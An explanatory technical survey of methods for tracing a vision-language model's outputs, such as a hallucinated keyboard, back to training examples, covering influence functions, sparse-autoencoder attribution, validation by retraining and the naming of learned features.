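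Suppose a photograph captioned "my new laptop" ranks near the top of the training examples that influenced the false mention of a keyboard. If the photograph shows a separate keyboard, the pair may have taught CLIP to treat a laptop alone and a laptop with a keyboard as the same thing. If it doesn't, the pair may have affected how the model represents desks, or may only have served as a useful negative example for other captions. A caption that listed the laptop, the keyboard and the lamp would rule out some of these explanations.

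Vague captions may also rank higher than they should. TRAK's factor $1-p_i$ is largest for pairs the model can't match, and a caption such as "untitled" gives it nothing to match. A related problem arose in ECIF with mismatched pairs. The top of a ranked list drawn from web data could therefore contain many pairs with poor captions, which are also the hardest to interpret.

An investigator can learn more from the list by comparing it with a baseline. They might take the 100 highest-ranked pairs and 100 random pairs whose captions mention a laptop, then check each photograph for a separate keyboard and each caption for the word "keyboard". If 40 of the top-ranked photographs and 20 of the random ones show a keyboard, while the word is equally rare in both sets of captions, it is reasonable to suspect that unmentioned keyboards influenced the output.

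## Tracing influence to phrases and image regions

Comparing the highest-ranked pairs with random ones can suggest that keyboards the captions don't mention matter across many photographs, but it can't show what mattered in any one photograph. Suppose a photograph of a laptop, a separate keyboard and a lamp, captioned "my new laptop", ranks high. Its influence score is one number for the whole pair. To find out whether the keyboard was responsible for the high score, an investigator has to divide that number among the caption's words and the picture's parts.

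In a generative VLM, a training example's influence can be divided among the answer's tokens, because the training loss is a sum over those tokens and the gradient is therefore a sum too. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, object that these shares are unreliable because the words of a text are strongly correlated. For example, the share for "laptop" is the effect of giving more weight to the model's prediction of "laptop", but that prediction also depends on the preceding words "my new". A more basic problem is that this method gives no score to image regions, such as the keyboard in the photograph, because the model is never trained to predict the image and so no part of the loss belongs to an image patch.

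Yu and colleagues work with text models. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features inside the model, then divide the influence among those features instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

At every layer, a language model holds a vector for each position in its input, which in a VLM can be a word or an image patch. Single entries of that vector rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that the network represents more things than the vector has entries, so it spreads each one over many entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers call these features latents. In the version that Yao and colleagues use, a vector $x$ goes through three steps:

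$$a=W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad r=\text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(a)),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,r+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder gives every latent a score $a$. TopK keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors of the active latents, weighted by their activations $r$. Training adjusts the matrices so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Yao and colleagues use 8,192 latents, of which at most 128 can be active at one position.

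Nothing in this training refers to keyboards or desks. People attach such names afterwards, by looking at what activates each latent.

### Influence through a latent

Yu and colleagues insert the SAE at one layer of the model, so that the layers above receive $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. A training example's influence on an output then depends on the example's latent activations. The method estimates how much of the influence would disappear if one latent at one position were inactive:

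$$A_{tj}=-r_{tj}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_{tj}},\qquad P=g_*^\top C^{-1}g(R)$$

Here $r_{tj}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at position $t$ of the training example, and $R$ stands for all of the example's activations. The influence function uses $g_*$, the gradient of the target loss; $g(R)$, the gradient of the training example's loss; and $C$, the approximate curvature. $P$ is the influence with its sign reversed, so a negative $A_{tj}$ means the latent at that position makes the target output more likely.

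The invented figures below divide the influence of the "my new laptop" pair on the word "keyboard".

| Latent | Caption | Laptop region | Keyboard region | Lamp region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of keys | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Desks | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Lamps | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

In this example, two-thirds of the total comes from the separate keyboard, which the caption doesn't mention. That would favour the explanation that the model learned something about keyboards from the pair over the explanation that the pair only affected how the model represents desks.

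The formula multiplies an activation by a slope, which would be exact only if influence fell in a straight line as the latent switched off. It doesn't, so in real figures the entries may not add up to the pair's influence score. An investigator should compare their sum with that score before treating the entries as percentages.

Positions are also less exact than they appear in the table. By the middle of the network, attention has moved information between positions, so the vector at a lamp patch may carry information about the keyboard next to it. The sum for a region of 60 patches has 60 terms, while the sum for "new laptop" has only a few, so it is safer to compare regions of similar size than to compare a region with a phrase.

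### Fitting latents to pictures

MOSAIC, by Yao and colleagues, extends this method to VLMs. They tested it on versions of Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B fine-tuned on VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people), CheXpert (chest X-rays) or GQA (everyday scenes).

An ordinary SAE is poorly suited to the task because its latents respond to too much of the picture. On GQA with Qwen, a latent's visual footprint, the share of image patches on which it is active, was 0.688. A map of such a latent could hardly separate a keyboard from a lamp. MOSAIC therefore trains its SAE with extra objectives:

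1. **Share one dictionary.** The same SAE processes image and text positions, at a layer just past the middle of the network. It first learns only to reconstruct the vectors. When the researchers applied strong phrase-region alignment from the start, 41% of the latents became permanently inactive.
2. **Group patches into regions.** Patches belong together if they are close and attend to each other.
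3. **Penalise spread.** A latent costs more if it is active in many regions.
4. **Align phrases with regions.** The phrase "cough medicine" and the part of the picture that shows the bottle should activate the same latents.
5. **Reduce overlap.** A further penalty discourages latents whose activity is correlated.
6. **Divide the influence.** MOSAIC computes $A_{tj}$ for each latent and position, then adds up the positions in each phrase and each region.

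For the third step, let $e_{jm}$ be the square root of the share of patches in region $m$ where latent $j$ is active. For an image with $M$ regions, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{j,m}e_{jm}+\frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_j\Big(\sum_m e_{jm}\Big)^2$$

In an image with four equal regions, a latent that fills one region has $e$ values that sum to 1. A latent active on a quarter of each region covers the same number of patches, but its four values of 0.5 sum to 2. The first term is therefore twice as large for this latent, and the second is four times as large.

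With these objectives, the footprint on GQA with Qwen fell from 0.688 to 0.120. The training penalises large footprints directly, so this drop shows that the penalty works but doesn't show that the latents are active in the right regions. In a more informative test, the researchers switched off a latent at the patches where it was active and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the word most associated with that latent. They expressed the result as a share of the damage from removing all visual information, then subtracted the share for a control latent. On VizWiz with Qwen, the ordinary SAE scored 0.048, the SAE with only the spatial penalties 0.012, and the full version 0.084. The spatial penalties alone weakened the link between word and region, and alignment was needed to restore it.

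#### Where the alignment comes from

MOSAIC matches each phrase to the image region the VLM attends to most for that phrase, without human labels for these matches. It treats the other regions of the image as wrong answers in a contrastive loss. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this signal may be noisy or incomplete.

The weakness matters especially for hallucinations, because the rule picks a region for every phrase, even one that describes nothing in the picture. Suppose a caption wrongly mentions a separate keyboard, and the model attends to the laptop's built-in keys when it processes the word. The alignment would then train the dictionary to treat the word and those keys as the same concept. The resulting map would look coherent but repeat the model's mistake. Boxes that people draw around keyboards would provide an independent check.

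The SAE also has to preserve the model's behaviour, or the explanation describes a different model. Inserting the SAE at layer 19 barely changed Gemma's accuracy on GQA, which went from 59.1% to 58.7%. Inserting it at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 33.2%, lower than before any fine-tuning.

### Removing latents

To test whether the latents matter, Yao and colleagues ranked them for each test question by their total influence across the retrieved training examples. On GQA, removing the top 256 changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active latents. Keeping only the top 64 latents preserved the original answer for 75.0% of questions with the influence ranking and 48.3% with the activation ranking. The test may have used only 60 questions, since all four percentages fit that number and the study uses 60 examples elsewhere. Even so, a difference of 23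 changed answers to 5 would be hard to attribute to chance.

The experiment shows that these latents affect the answer, but not that the named training examples produced them, because the researchers changed the model's activations without changing its training. A latent for jeans could be essential to the answer "jeans" regardless of which photographs the model learned it from.

The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to rank latents by the answer's gradient with respect to each one, without using any training data. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) presents such a method for a text model and reports that the latents it chose steered the model's answers better than those of a baseline ranking, although the effect was modest. Activation and firing frequency are weaker baselines, since a latent can be very active without affecting the answer. If a gradient ranking changed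 as many of Gemma's answers as MOSAIC's did, the ablation would not be evidence for the training-data part of the method.

### Removing the image

Yao and colleagues also recomputed the influence scores after removing the image from each test example. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between rankings with and without the image ranged from 0.543 to 0.795 for latents and from −0.797 to −0.564 for training examples. They conclude that visual evidence changes which training examples support a prediction much more than it changes the concepts involved.

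Much of the strongly negative correlation may come from how MOSAIC selects examples, rather than from a tendency for the examples that matter most with the image to matter least without it. MOSAIC computes full influence scores only for the candidates that pass its gradient filter. It retrieves one pool of candidates with the image and another without, and the two pools share few examples. The reported correlations cover every example in either pool, but Yao and colleagues don't state what score an example receives in the condition where the filter dropped it. If the score is zero, nearly every example ranks high in one condition and ties for last in the other, so the correlation has to be negative.

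The fourth column below shows the correlation this would produce if the scores of the shared examples were unrelated. "Overlap" is the number of shared examples divided by the number in either pool.

| Dataset and model | Overlap | Reported correlation | Expected from the overlap alone | Reported correlation, shared examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | −0.564 | −0.63 | 0.260 |
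| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | −0.755 | −0.76 | 0.183 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | −0.793 | −0.81 | 0.279 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | −0.774 | −0.75 | −0.063 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | −0.606 | −0.59 | 0.570 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | −0.797 | −0.80 | 0.850 |

The match is close enough that the negative values are probably an artefact of the two pools. Five of the six correlations are positive on the shared examples, but these are also uncertain because there are so few of them. With pools of 100, an overlap of 0.026 would mean about five shared examples.

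The sign of the influence scores is a less likely cause, since MOSAIC ranks training examples by the absolute size of their influence. Sign could affect the latent correlations, though. They also use absolute values, so a latent that supported an answer with the image and opposed it without the image would count as stable. MOSAIC also doesn't filter latents in advance, so the latent rankings avoid the problem that lowers the example correlations. The two sets of correlations are therefore not a fair comparison of how stable concepts and examples are.

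The small overlap shows that the filter retrieves almost entirely different training examples without the image. This is expected, because image tokens make up 93% of a VizWiz sequence and the filter compares gradients.

### What MOSAIC leaves out

MOSAIC ranks only fine-tuning examples, so it can't show where a latent came from if the model had it before fine-tuning. When it links a "medicine" latent to a fine-tuning photograph of cough medicine, the photograph may only have taught the model how to phrase a caption about medicine.

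The method also estimates only how a training example would change the weights above the SAE, which leaves out the image encoder and the other layers below it. If fine-tuning changed how those lower layers represent keys, the score would miss that effect. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, but the influence estimate covers about 600 million weights, so it seems to include changes to weights that LoRA kept fixed.

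Within these limits, the breakdown can help explain a puzzling ranking. For one X-ray question about edema (fluid in the lungs), the top-ranked training example was a question about a different finding, consolidation, but its report mentioned congestion in the blood vessels of the lungs, which is closely related to edema. An investigator who saw only the labels might dismiss the match, whereas scores for each phrase could show whether the mention of congestion accounted for the example's influence.

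Yao and colleagues list stronger validation against retraining as future work. A direct test of a claim about an image region would be to paint over the keyboards in the top-ranked photographs, leave the captions unchanged, and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Attribution for a chosen concept

MOSAIC divides up the training example. Other researchers have made the target more specific instead. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that influence on a particular output tends to favour training texts with similar wording. They replace the gradient of the output's loss with the gradient of a concept's activation:

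$$I_v=\nabla_\theta\langle v,a(x_*)\rangle^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

Here $a(x_*)$ is the model's internal vector for the test input, and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept, such as an SAE latent. For the false keyboard, the target would be the activation of a keyboard latent on the photograph of the lone laptop. The ranking could then include examples that make the model represent a keyboard even though their captions never use the word.

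Kowal and colleagues tested the method on text models fine-tuned on data that was half harmless and half bad, such as incorrect medical advice. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept Influence reduced the ratings more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. This evidence is more direct than MOSAIC's ablations because it comes from changing the training data. But the experiments measured a broad trait in text models, and they provide little evidence about a single wrong object in a description.

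They also tried a shortcut that ignores gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. But it has the same weakness as a nearest-neighbour search, because an example can strongly activate a concept even if the model learned nothing new from it.

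*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. To isolate Pikachu in a pencil drawing, the method compares the model's noise predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". It then looks for training images that would push the model toward that difference.

The clearest test used a model trained on coloured shapes but never on a red triangle. When the model generated a red triangle, DAS and D-TRAK, two existing methods that score whole images, ranked ten triangles at the top, none of them red. Concept-TRAK could target shape and colour separately. On average, 80% of its top ten images were triangles when the target was the shape, and 90% were red when the target was the colour. This difference matters for the keyboard case because a false description is also a new combination,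 whose parts may come from different training examples.

The Concept-TRAK paper doesn't check these rankings by removing data and retraining. It argues that concepts such as eyeglasses are so common in its face dataset that plenty of examples would remain after removing half the data, and that retraining image generators many times takes too much computation. Its test counts a training image as correct if it shows the concept, so an object detector that returned photographs of keyboards would get a perfect score for that concept without tracing any influence.

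## Checking whether a trace is correct

Suppose a trace attributes the false keyboard to 400 descriptions in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. The claim is that LLaVA would have been less likely to write "keyboard" if it had been trained without them. This is plausible if the photographs they describe all show desks, but testing it requires training a model on changed data.

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) define a set of training images as influential if a model retrained from scratch without them can't reproduce the generated image. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers also use tests that need less but give weaker evidence.

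### Retraining on random subsets

The most thorough test checks the low scores as well as the high ones. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure the output of interest, such as the probability of "keyboard". They also predict each output from the attribution scores, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets. With $m$ subsets and no ties, it is

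$$\text{LDS}=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $i$. Researchers usually average the LDS over many outputs.

The figures below are invented. Four training examples have scores of 3 (A), 2 (B), 1 (C) and −1 (D), where a positive score means the example makes "keyboard" more likely.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual probability of "keyboard" | Actual rank |
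|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 24% | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 14% | 3 |
| A, D | 2 | 3 | 17% | 2 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | 6% | 4 |

The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Four subsets are far too few for a real test, because a random ordering would score 0.8 or more one time in six.

The LDS compares only rankings, so it doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found that the effects predicted by TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. The LDS also assumes that the effects of separate examples can be added together. Wang and colleagues avoided the LDS because that assumption doesn't hold for their method or for methods that match image features.

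Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, applied the LDS to a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on artworks. They computed attribution scores from one part of the network at a time, and the LDS varied widely between parts. The key, query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which connect the image to the prompt, did worse than the output matrices of the attention layers. Wang and colleagues, however, got better results when their method changed only the cross-attention keys and values. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two methods work differently. But an investigator who traces only some layers to save computation may need to choose different layers for each method.

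### Removing the highest-ranked examples

A more direct test of a particular trace is to delete the examples it names, retrain, and measure the output again. This needs two controls that delete the same number of examples. Deleting random examples shows how much the output changes regardless of which examples are removed. Deleting the nearest neighbours shows whether the attribution method does better than a similarity search that takes little compute. Each condition also needs several training runs to average out chance differences. TRAK passed a test of this kind on small CLIP-style models.

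Wang and colleagues ran the test on text-to-image models trained on about 100,000 COCO images. They retrained a model from scratch for each generated image and each attribution method they compared. They measured how much the loss on the generated image rose, and how much the image changed when the new model started from the same random noise and prompt. The second measure works because diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to produce similar images from the same noise. They report that their method identified influential images better than earlier methods.

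Small changes to a method can have a large effect on the result. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* repeats the removal test on a language model trained on factual texts. The study replaces the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, when computing gradients. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

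If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the alternative, so a text that clearly states a fact can score low because the model already knows the fact. With the largest number of texts removed, switching to the alternative gradient increased the fall in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the fall increased from 30% to 46% when the researchers switched gradients and scored each text by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. Park and colleagues had reported a 34% fall for TRAK in a similar test, so a method that works well in one setting may not work as well in another.

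### Planting examples with a known effect

Researchers can also add training examples that teach something new, then check whether a trace identifies them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on fictitious facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the added documents. If $N$ documents state a fact, the test measures the share of them ranked in the top $N$.

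The researchers also added distractors, documents that resembled the test question but concerned an irrelevant function. These reduced TRAK's share to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's. A trace of LLaVA's output could fail in the same way, by favouring answers worded like the description under investigation. BM25, a word-matching search that doesn't use the model at all, did well because each function had a unique name. A good result on planted data therefore doesn't prove that a method measures influence.

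Li and colleagues planted images in Stable Diffusion's fine-tuning data. They made 600 pictures, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, then generated new pictures that combined them. They counted a trace as correct if the top ten training images shared the relevant subject, style or background. This test is weaker than the one with fictitious facts, because Stable Diffusion had almost certainly learned what a beach looks like before it was fine-tuned on the 20 planted beach pictures.

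To test a method for tracing the keyboard hallucination, an investigator could invent an object, write a few hundred descriptions that falsely place it beside laptops pictured alone, and fine-tune LLaVA on them. If LLaVA then reports the object beside other laptops, tracing that error should lead to the planted descriptions. If it does, the method can find the source of this kind of hallucination, though the examples behind the keyboard hallucination might be more widely spread through the training data.

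### Unlearning and single training steps

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves more as if it had never trained on certain examples. To unlearn an item $z$, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$-\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top F(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The first term raises the loss on $z$. The second term penalises changes to the trained model's weights $\hat\theta$, using a matrix $F$ that estimates how much each weight matters for the $n$ training examples. To test a trace, an investigator could make the model unlearn the descriptions identified in the trace and check whether "keyboard" becomes less likely.

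Unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, but the result is harder to interpret because the model may simply have become worse at describing laptops. The investigator should therefore also unlearn a random set of laptop descriptions for comparison. Wang and colleagues show that influence functions can be understood as approximations to unlearning. If the trace used influence functions, the test may share its approximations, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

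*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a test that needs even less compute. It takes one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measures how much the probability of the output changes. The results show why a random control matters. In a model trained on books, training on ten passages chosen by an existing method, TrackStar, changed the probability by an average of 56%, but training on ten random passages changed it by 50%. Passages chosen by the study's own method changed it by 355%. Removing those passages and retraining also raised the loss more than removing the passages other methods chose, but the researchers tried this on only four outputs.

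### When many examples teach the same thing

A correct trace can find no influential examples even when the training data caused the behaviour. Web image data contain many near-copies, because shops, news sites and blogs reuse the same photographs. Suppose 100 near-copies of one desk photograph all teach a model to report a keyboard, and the probability of "keyboard" after training on $k$ of them is $30k/(k+1)$ per cent. This formula is invented to illustrate that later copies add little.

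| Copies left in the training data | Probability of "keyboard" |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29.7% |
| 99 | 29.7% |
| 50 | 29.4% |
| 10 | 27.3% |
| 1 | 15.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing one copy lowers the probability by 0.003 percentage points. Adding up 100 such effects predicts a fall of 0.3 points, but removing all the copies lowers it by 29.7 points. Each copy's score is correct, but their sum underestimates the combined effect by a factor of about 100.

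The LDS is unlikely to reveal this problem, because dropping a random 1% of the data removes about one copy, and dropping half still leaves about 50. A method could predict these results well and still be wrong about what happens when every copy is gone. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how small language models learn grammar, trained 270 models with different groups of data removed. It still warns that influence functions may miss redundancy within a group of sentences.

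Reworded copies can also make a trace less accurate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* varied the number of differently worded documents stating each of 50 facts from 1 to 50. As the number rose, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Guessing would find about 2% in both cases. The drop may be partly because repetition makes the model more confident, which shrinks the usual gradients. Negative log-odds can give a high score to a document whose removal alone would change nothing, so the score is less accurate for one document but more useful for finding a group.

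An investigator can reduce the problem by grouping examples before tracing:

1. **Find copies of each image.** Perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, catch most simple copies. Image embeddings catch more, but may also join different photographs of similar desks.
2. **Compare the texts.** The same photograph captioned "my new laptop" and "laptop and keyboard" teaches two different things, so these pairs belong in separate groups.
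3. **Group examples that teach the same association.** For the keyboard, this could mean all descriptions that mention a separate keyboard beside a laptop, whatever the photograph.
4. **Score and remove whole groups.** The sum of a group's scores is useful for choosing which groups to test, but the table shows why it can't replace the removal. The control is a random group of the same size.

The investigator should define the groups before looking at the scores. Otherwise, they could keep enlarging a favoured group until removing it had an effect.

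### The dispute over influence functions

Even for a single example, influence estimates often fail to predict the result of retraining. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating the curvature, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. The last problem is the most serious because more accurate computation wouldn't fix it. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

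The best-known defence comes from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the difference between influence estimates and retraining without one example into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The estimate describes a change to the finished model, while retraining starts again from random weights.
- **Proximity.** Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the finished ones.
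- **Non-convergence.** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The estimate treats the effect as a straight line.
- **Solver error.** The computation only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

The first three accounted for most of the difference. In most of the networks tested, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. What they approximate is the **proximal Bregman response function** (PBRF), which gives the weights

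$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is calculated from the loss and measures how far the new model's output on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's. For outputs $u$ and $u'$, it is

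$$D_i(u,u')=\mathcal L_i(u)-\mathcal L_i(u')-\nabla\mathcal L_i(u')^\top(u-u')$$

The PBRF therefore describes a model that does worse on $z$ but otherwise keeps its outputs and weights close to those of the finished model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same interpretation for language models.

This defence is convincing, but it limits what a trace can explain. A high score would mean that LLaVA would be less likely to report the keyboard if it were adjusted to fit a certain description less well and otherwise stayed much the same. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples, which seems right. But it doesn't show that LLaVA would have avoided the error if it had been trained from scratch without the description, because it might have learned the same thing from other examples.

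#### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom instead calculate the effect of each example through the whole of training. Their method, MAGIC, gives every training example a weight $w_i$ of 1 and treats the final output $f$ as a function of all the weights. It fixes the model's starting point and the order of the data, so that nothing else can vary. Working backwards from the final model, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected each training step, and adds up the contributions. The prediction for removing a set $R$ is

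$$\hat f=f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one set of derivatives gives predictions for every possible subset of the data.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the data from a small image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. Some of this gap may exist because MAGIC predicts how one specific training run would have changed, whereas the other methods predict what an average run would do.

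MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share of training data removed rose to 20%, because the true effect of removing data is not linear. An exact derivative wouldn't solve the problem of near-copies either. In the example with 100 copies, it would still predict a fall of 0.3 points instead of 29.7.

For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so it is more practical for tracing a single important error than hundreds. On the small image classifier, one trace took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights $w_i$ have predictable effects, and standard training often isn't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could use the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but a trace then leaves out the data from those steps.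 For LLaVA-1.5, an investigator would have to rerun the training, possibly with changes, and the trace would then explain the new model.

### Reliability studies from 2026

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that also follow the course of training but approximate more than MAGIC does. The largest mismatch they found was between the formulas and the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step size and carries information over from earlier steps. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW and compared the predictions of both versions with the measured effects of single training examples. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

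| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every setting, but the results still depended heavily on the learning rate. Errors also grew with the amount of training that followed an example, which is a problem for tracing an output to the captions used to train LLaVA's connector, since all of LLaVA's instruction tuning comes later. The experiments measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step, so they don't show how well the formulas predict the effect of removing it entirely from a dataset that the model trains on several times.

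*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether influence scores can guide changes to a model's behaviour. The researchers studied how often four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They then retrained the models after deleting those examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to random examples as a control.

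Deleting or doubling the selected examples had inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to give answers had the opposite effect. Both changes worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but this doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour, because rewriting teaches the model something new. For example, adding "there is no separate keyboard" to LLaVA's laptop descriptions might stop the hallucination whatever its cause. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples with the most past influence need not be the best ones to train on next.

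Checking a trace with a second attribution method takes less compute than retraining, but methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 training documents for each model. The methods rely on gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from other models, or shared words. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when methods based on shared words were compared with methods based on embeddings.

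Two methods can disagree even when accuracy on this test is high. The researchers fitted a separate predictor for each output, and each predictor could reverse a method's ranking if that gave better predictions. Two methods could therefore appear to agree when one treats as helpful the documents that the other treats as harmful. This may be why influence functions and simpler gradient methods predicted each other well even though their average rank correlation was negligible. An investigator comparing two traces should check that they agree on the direction of each example's influence. Agreement between TRAK and EK-FAC would still be limited evidence that a trace is correct, since both use gradients and may share the same errors.

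These three studies mainly concern language models. Researchers have run retraining tests on small CLIP-style models and on text-to-image models, but there is less evidence for traces of generative VLMs. MOSAIC's ablations did not change the training data. Kamath and colleagues did change a VLM's training data in their counting experiment, but they were not testing a trace.

### What to report

A reader can judge a trace only if the investigator reports how they tested it. The example below uses invented results for the false keyboard.

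| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Stage of training covered | Instruction tuning only. The search left out CLIP's image-text pairs, the language model's text and the connector captions. |
| Intervention | Grouped near-copies, removed the 400 highest-ranked descriptions and repeated the instruction tuning five times. |
| Baseline | The probability of "keyboard" was 30% with all the data, 29% after removing 400 random laptop descriptions and 25% after removing the 400 nearest neighbours. |
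| Effect size | The probability fell to 18% on average, with a range of 16% to 21%. |
| Second method | A different gradient method also ranked 310 of the 400 among its top 400, with the same direction of influence. |

These results would support the claim that the 400 descriptions made the false keyboard more likely, but not that they were its only source, because the retrained models still gave "keyboard" a probability of 18%. That remaining probability could come from other instruction examples or from the training data that the search left out.

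## Choosing the labels that explanations are written in

An investigator who finds an internal feature that makes LLaVA write "keyboard" still has to name the feature. The possible names come from labels people gave to images or from word lists they compiled. If the right name is missing, the investigator will choose the closest available one, which will be wrong.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) shows this happening in CLIP. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, which gave each feature a vector $p$. They then compared $p$ with the CLIP text embedding $T(v)$ of every word $v$ in a list $V$ of 20,000 common English words, and chose the closest:

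$$\text{name}=\arg\max_{v\in V}\cos\big(p,\,T(v)\big)$$

Two features both got the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list of possible names, each feature got the more exact name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge respectively. The features hadn't changed, but someone who saw only the last pair of names might conclude that CLIP had learned to recognise cities.

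The formula returns a name for every feature, however poor the match, so an investigator should also report how similar each feature is to its name. In a user study, features with low similarity to their names were less likely to respond to a single recognisable thing.

### One classifier and two probe sets

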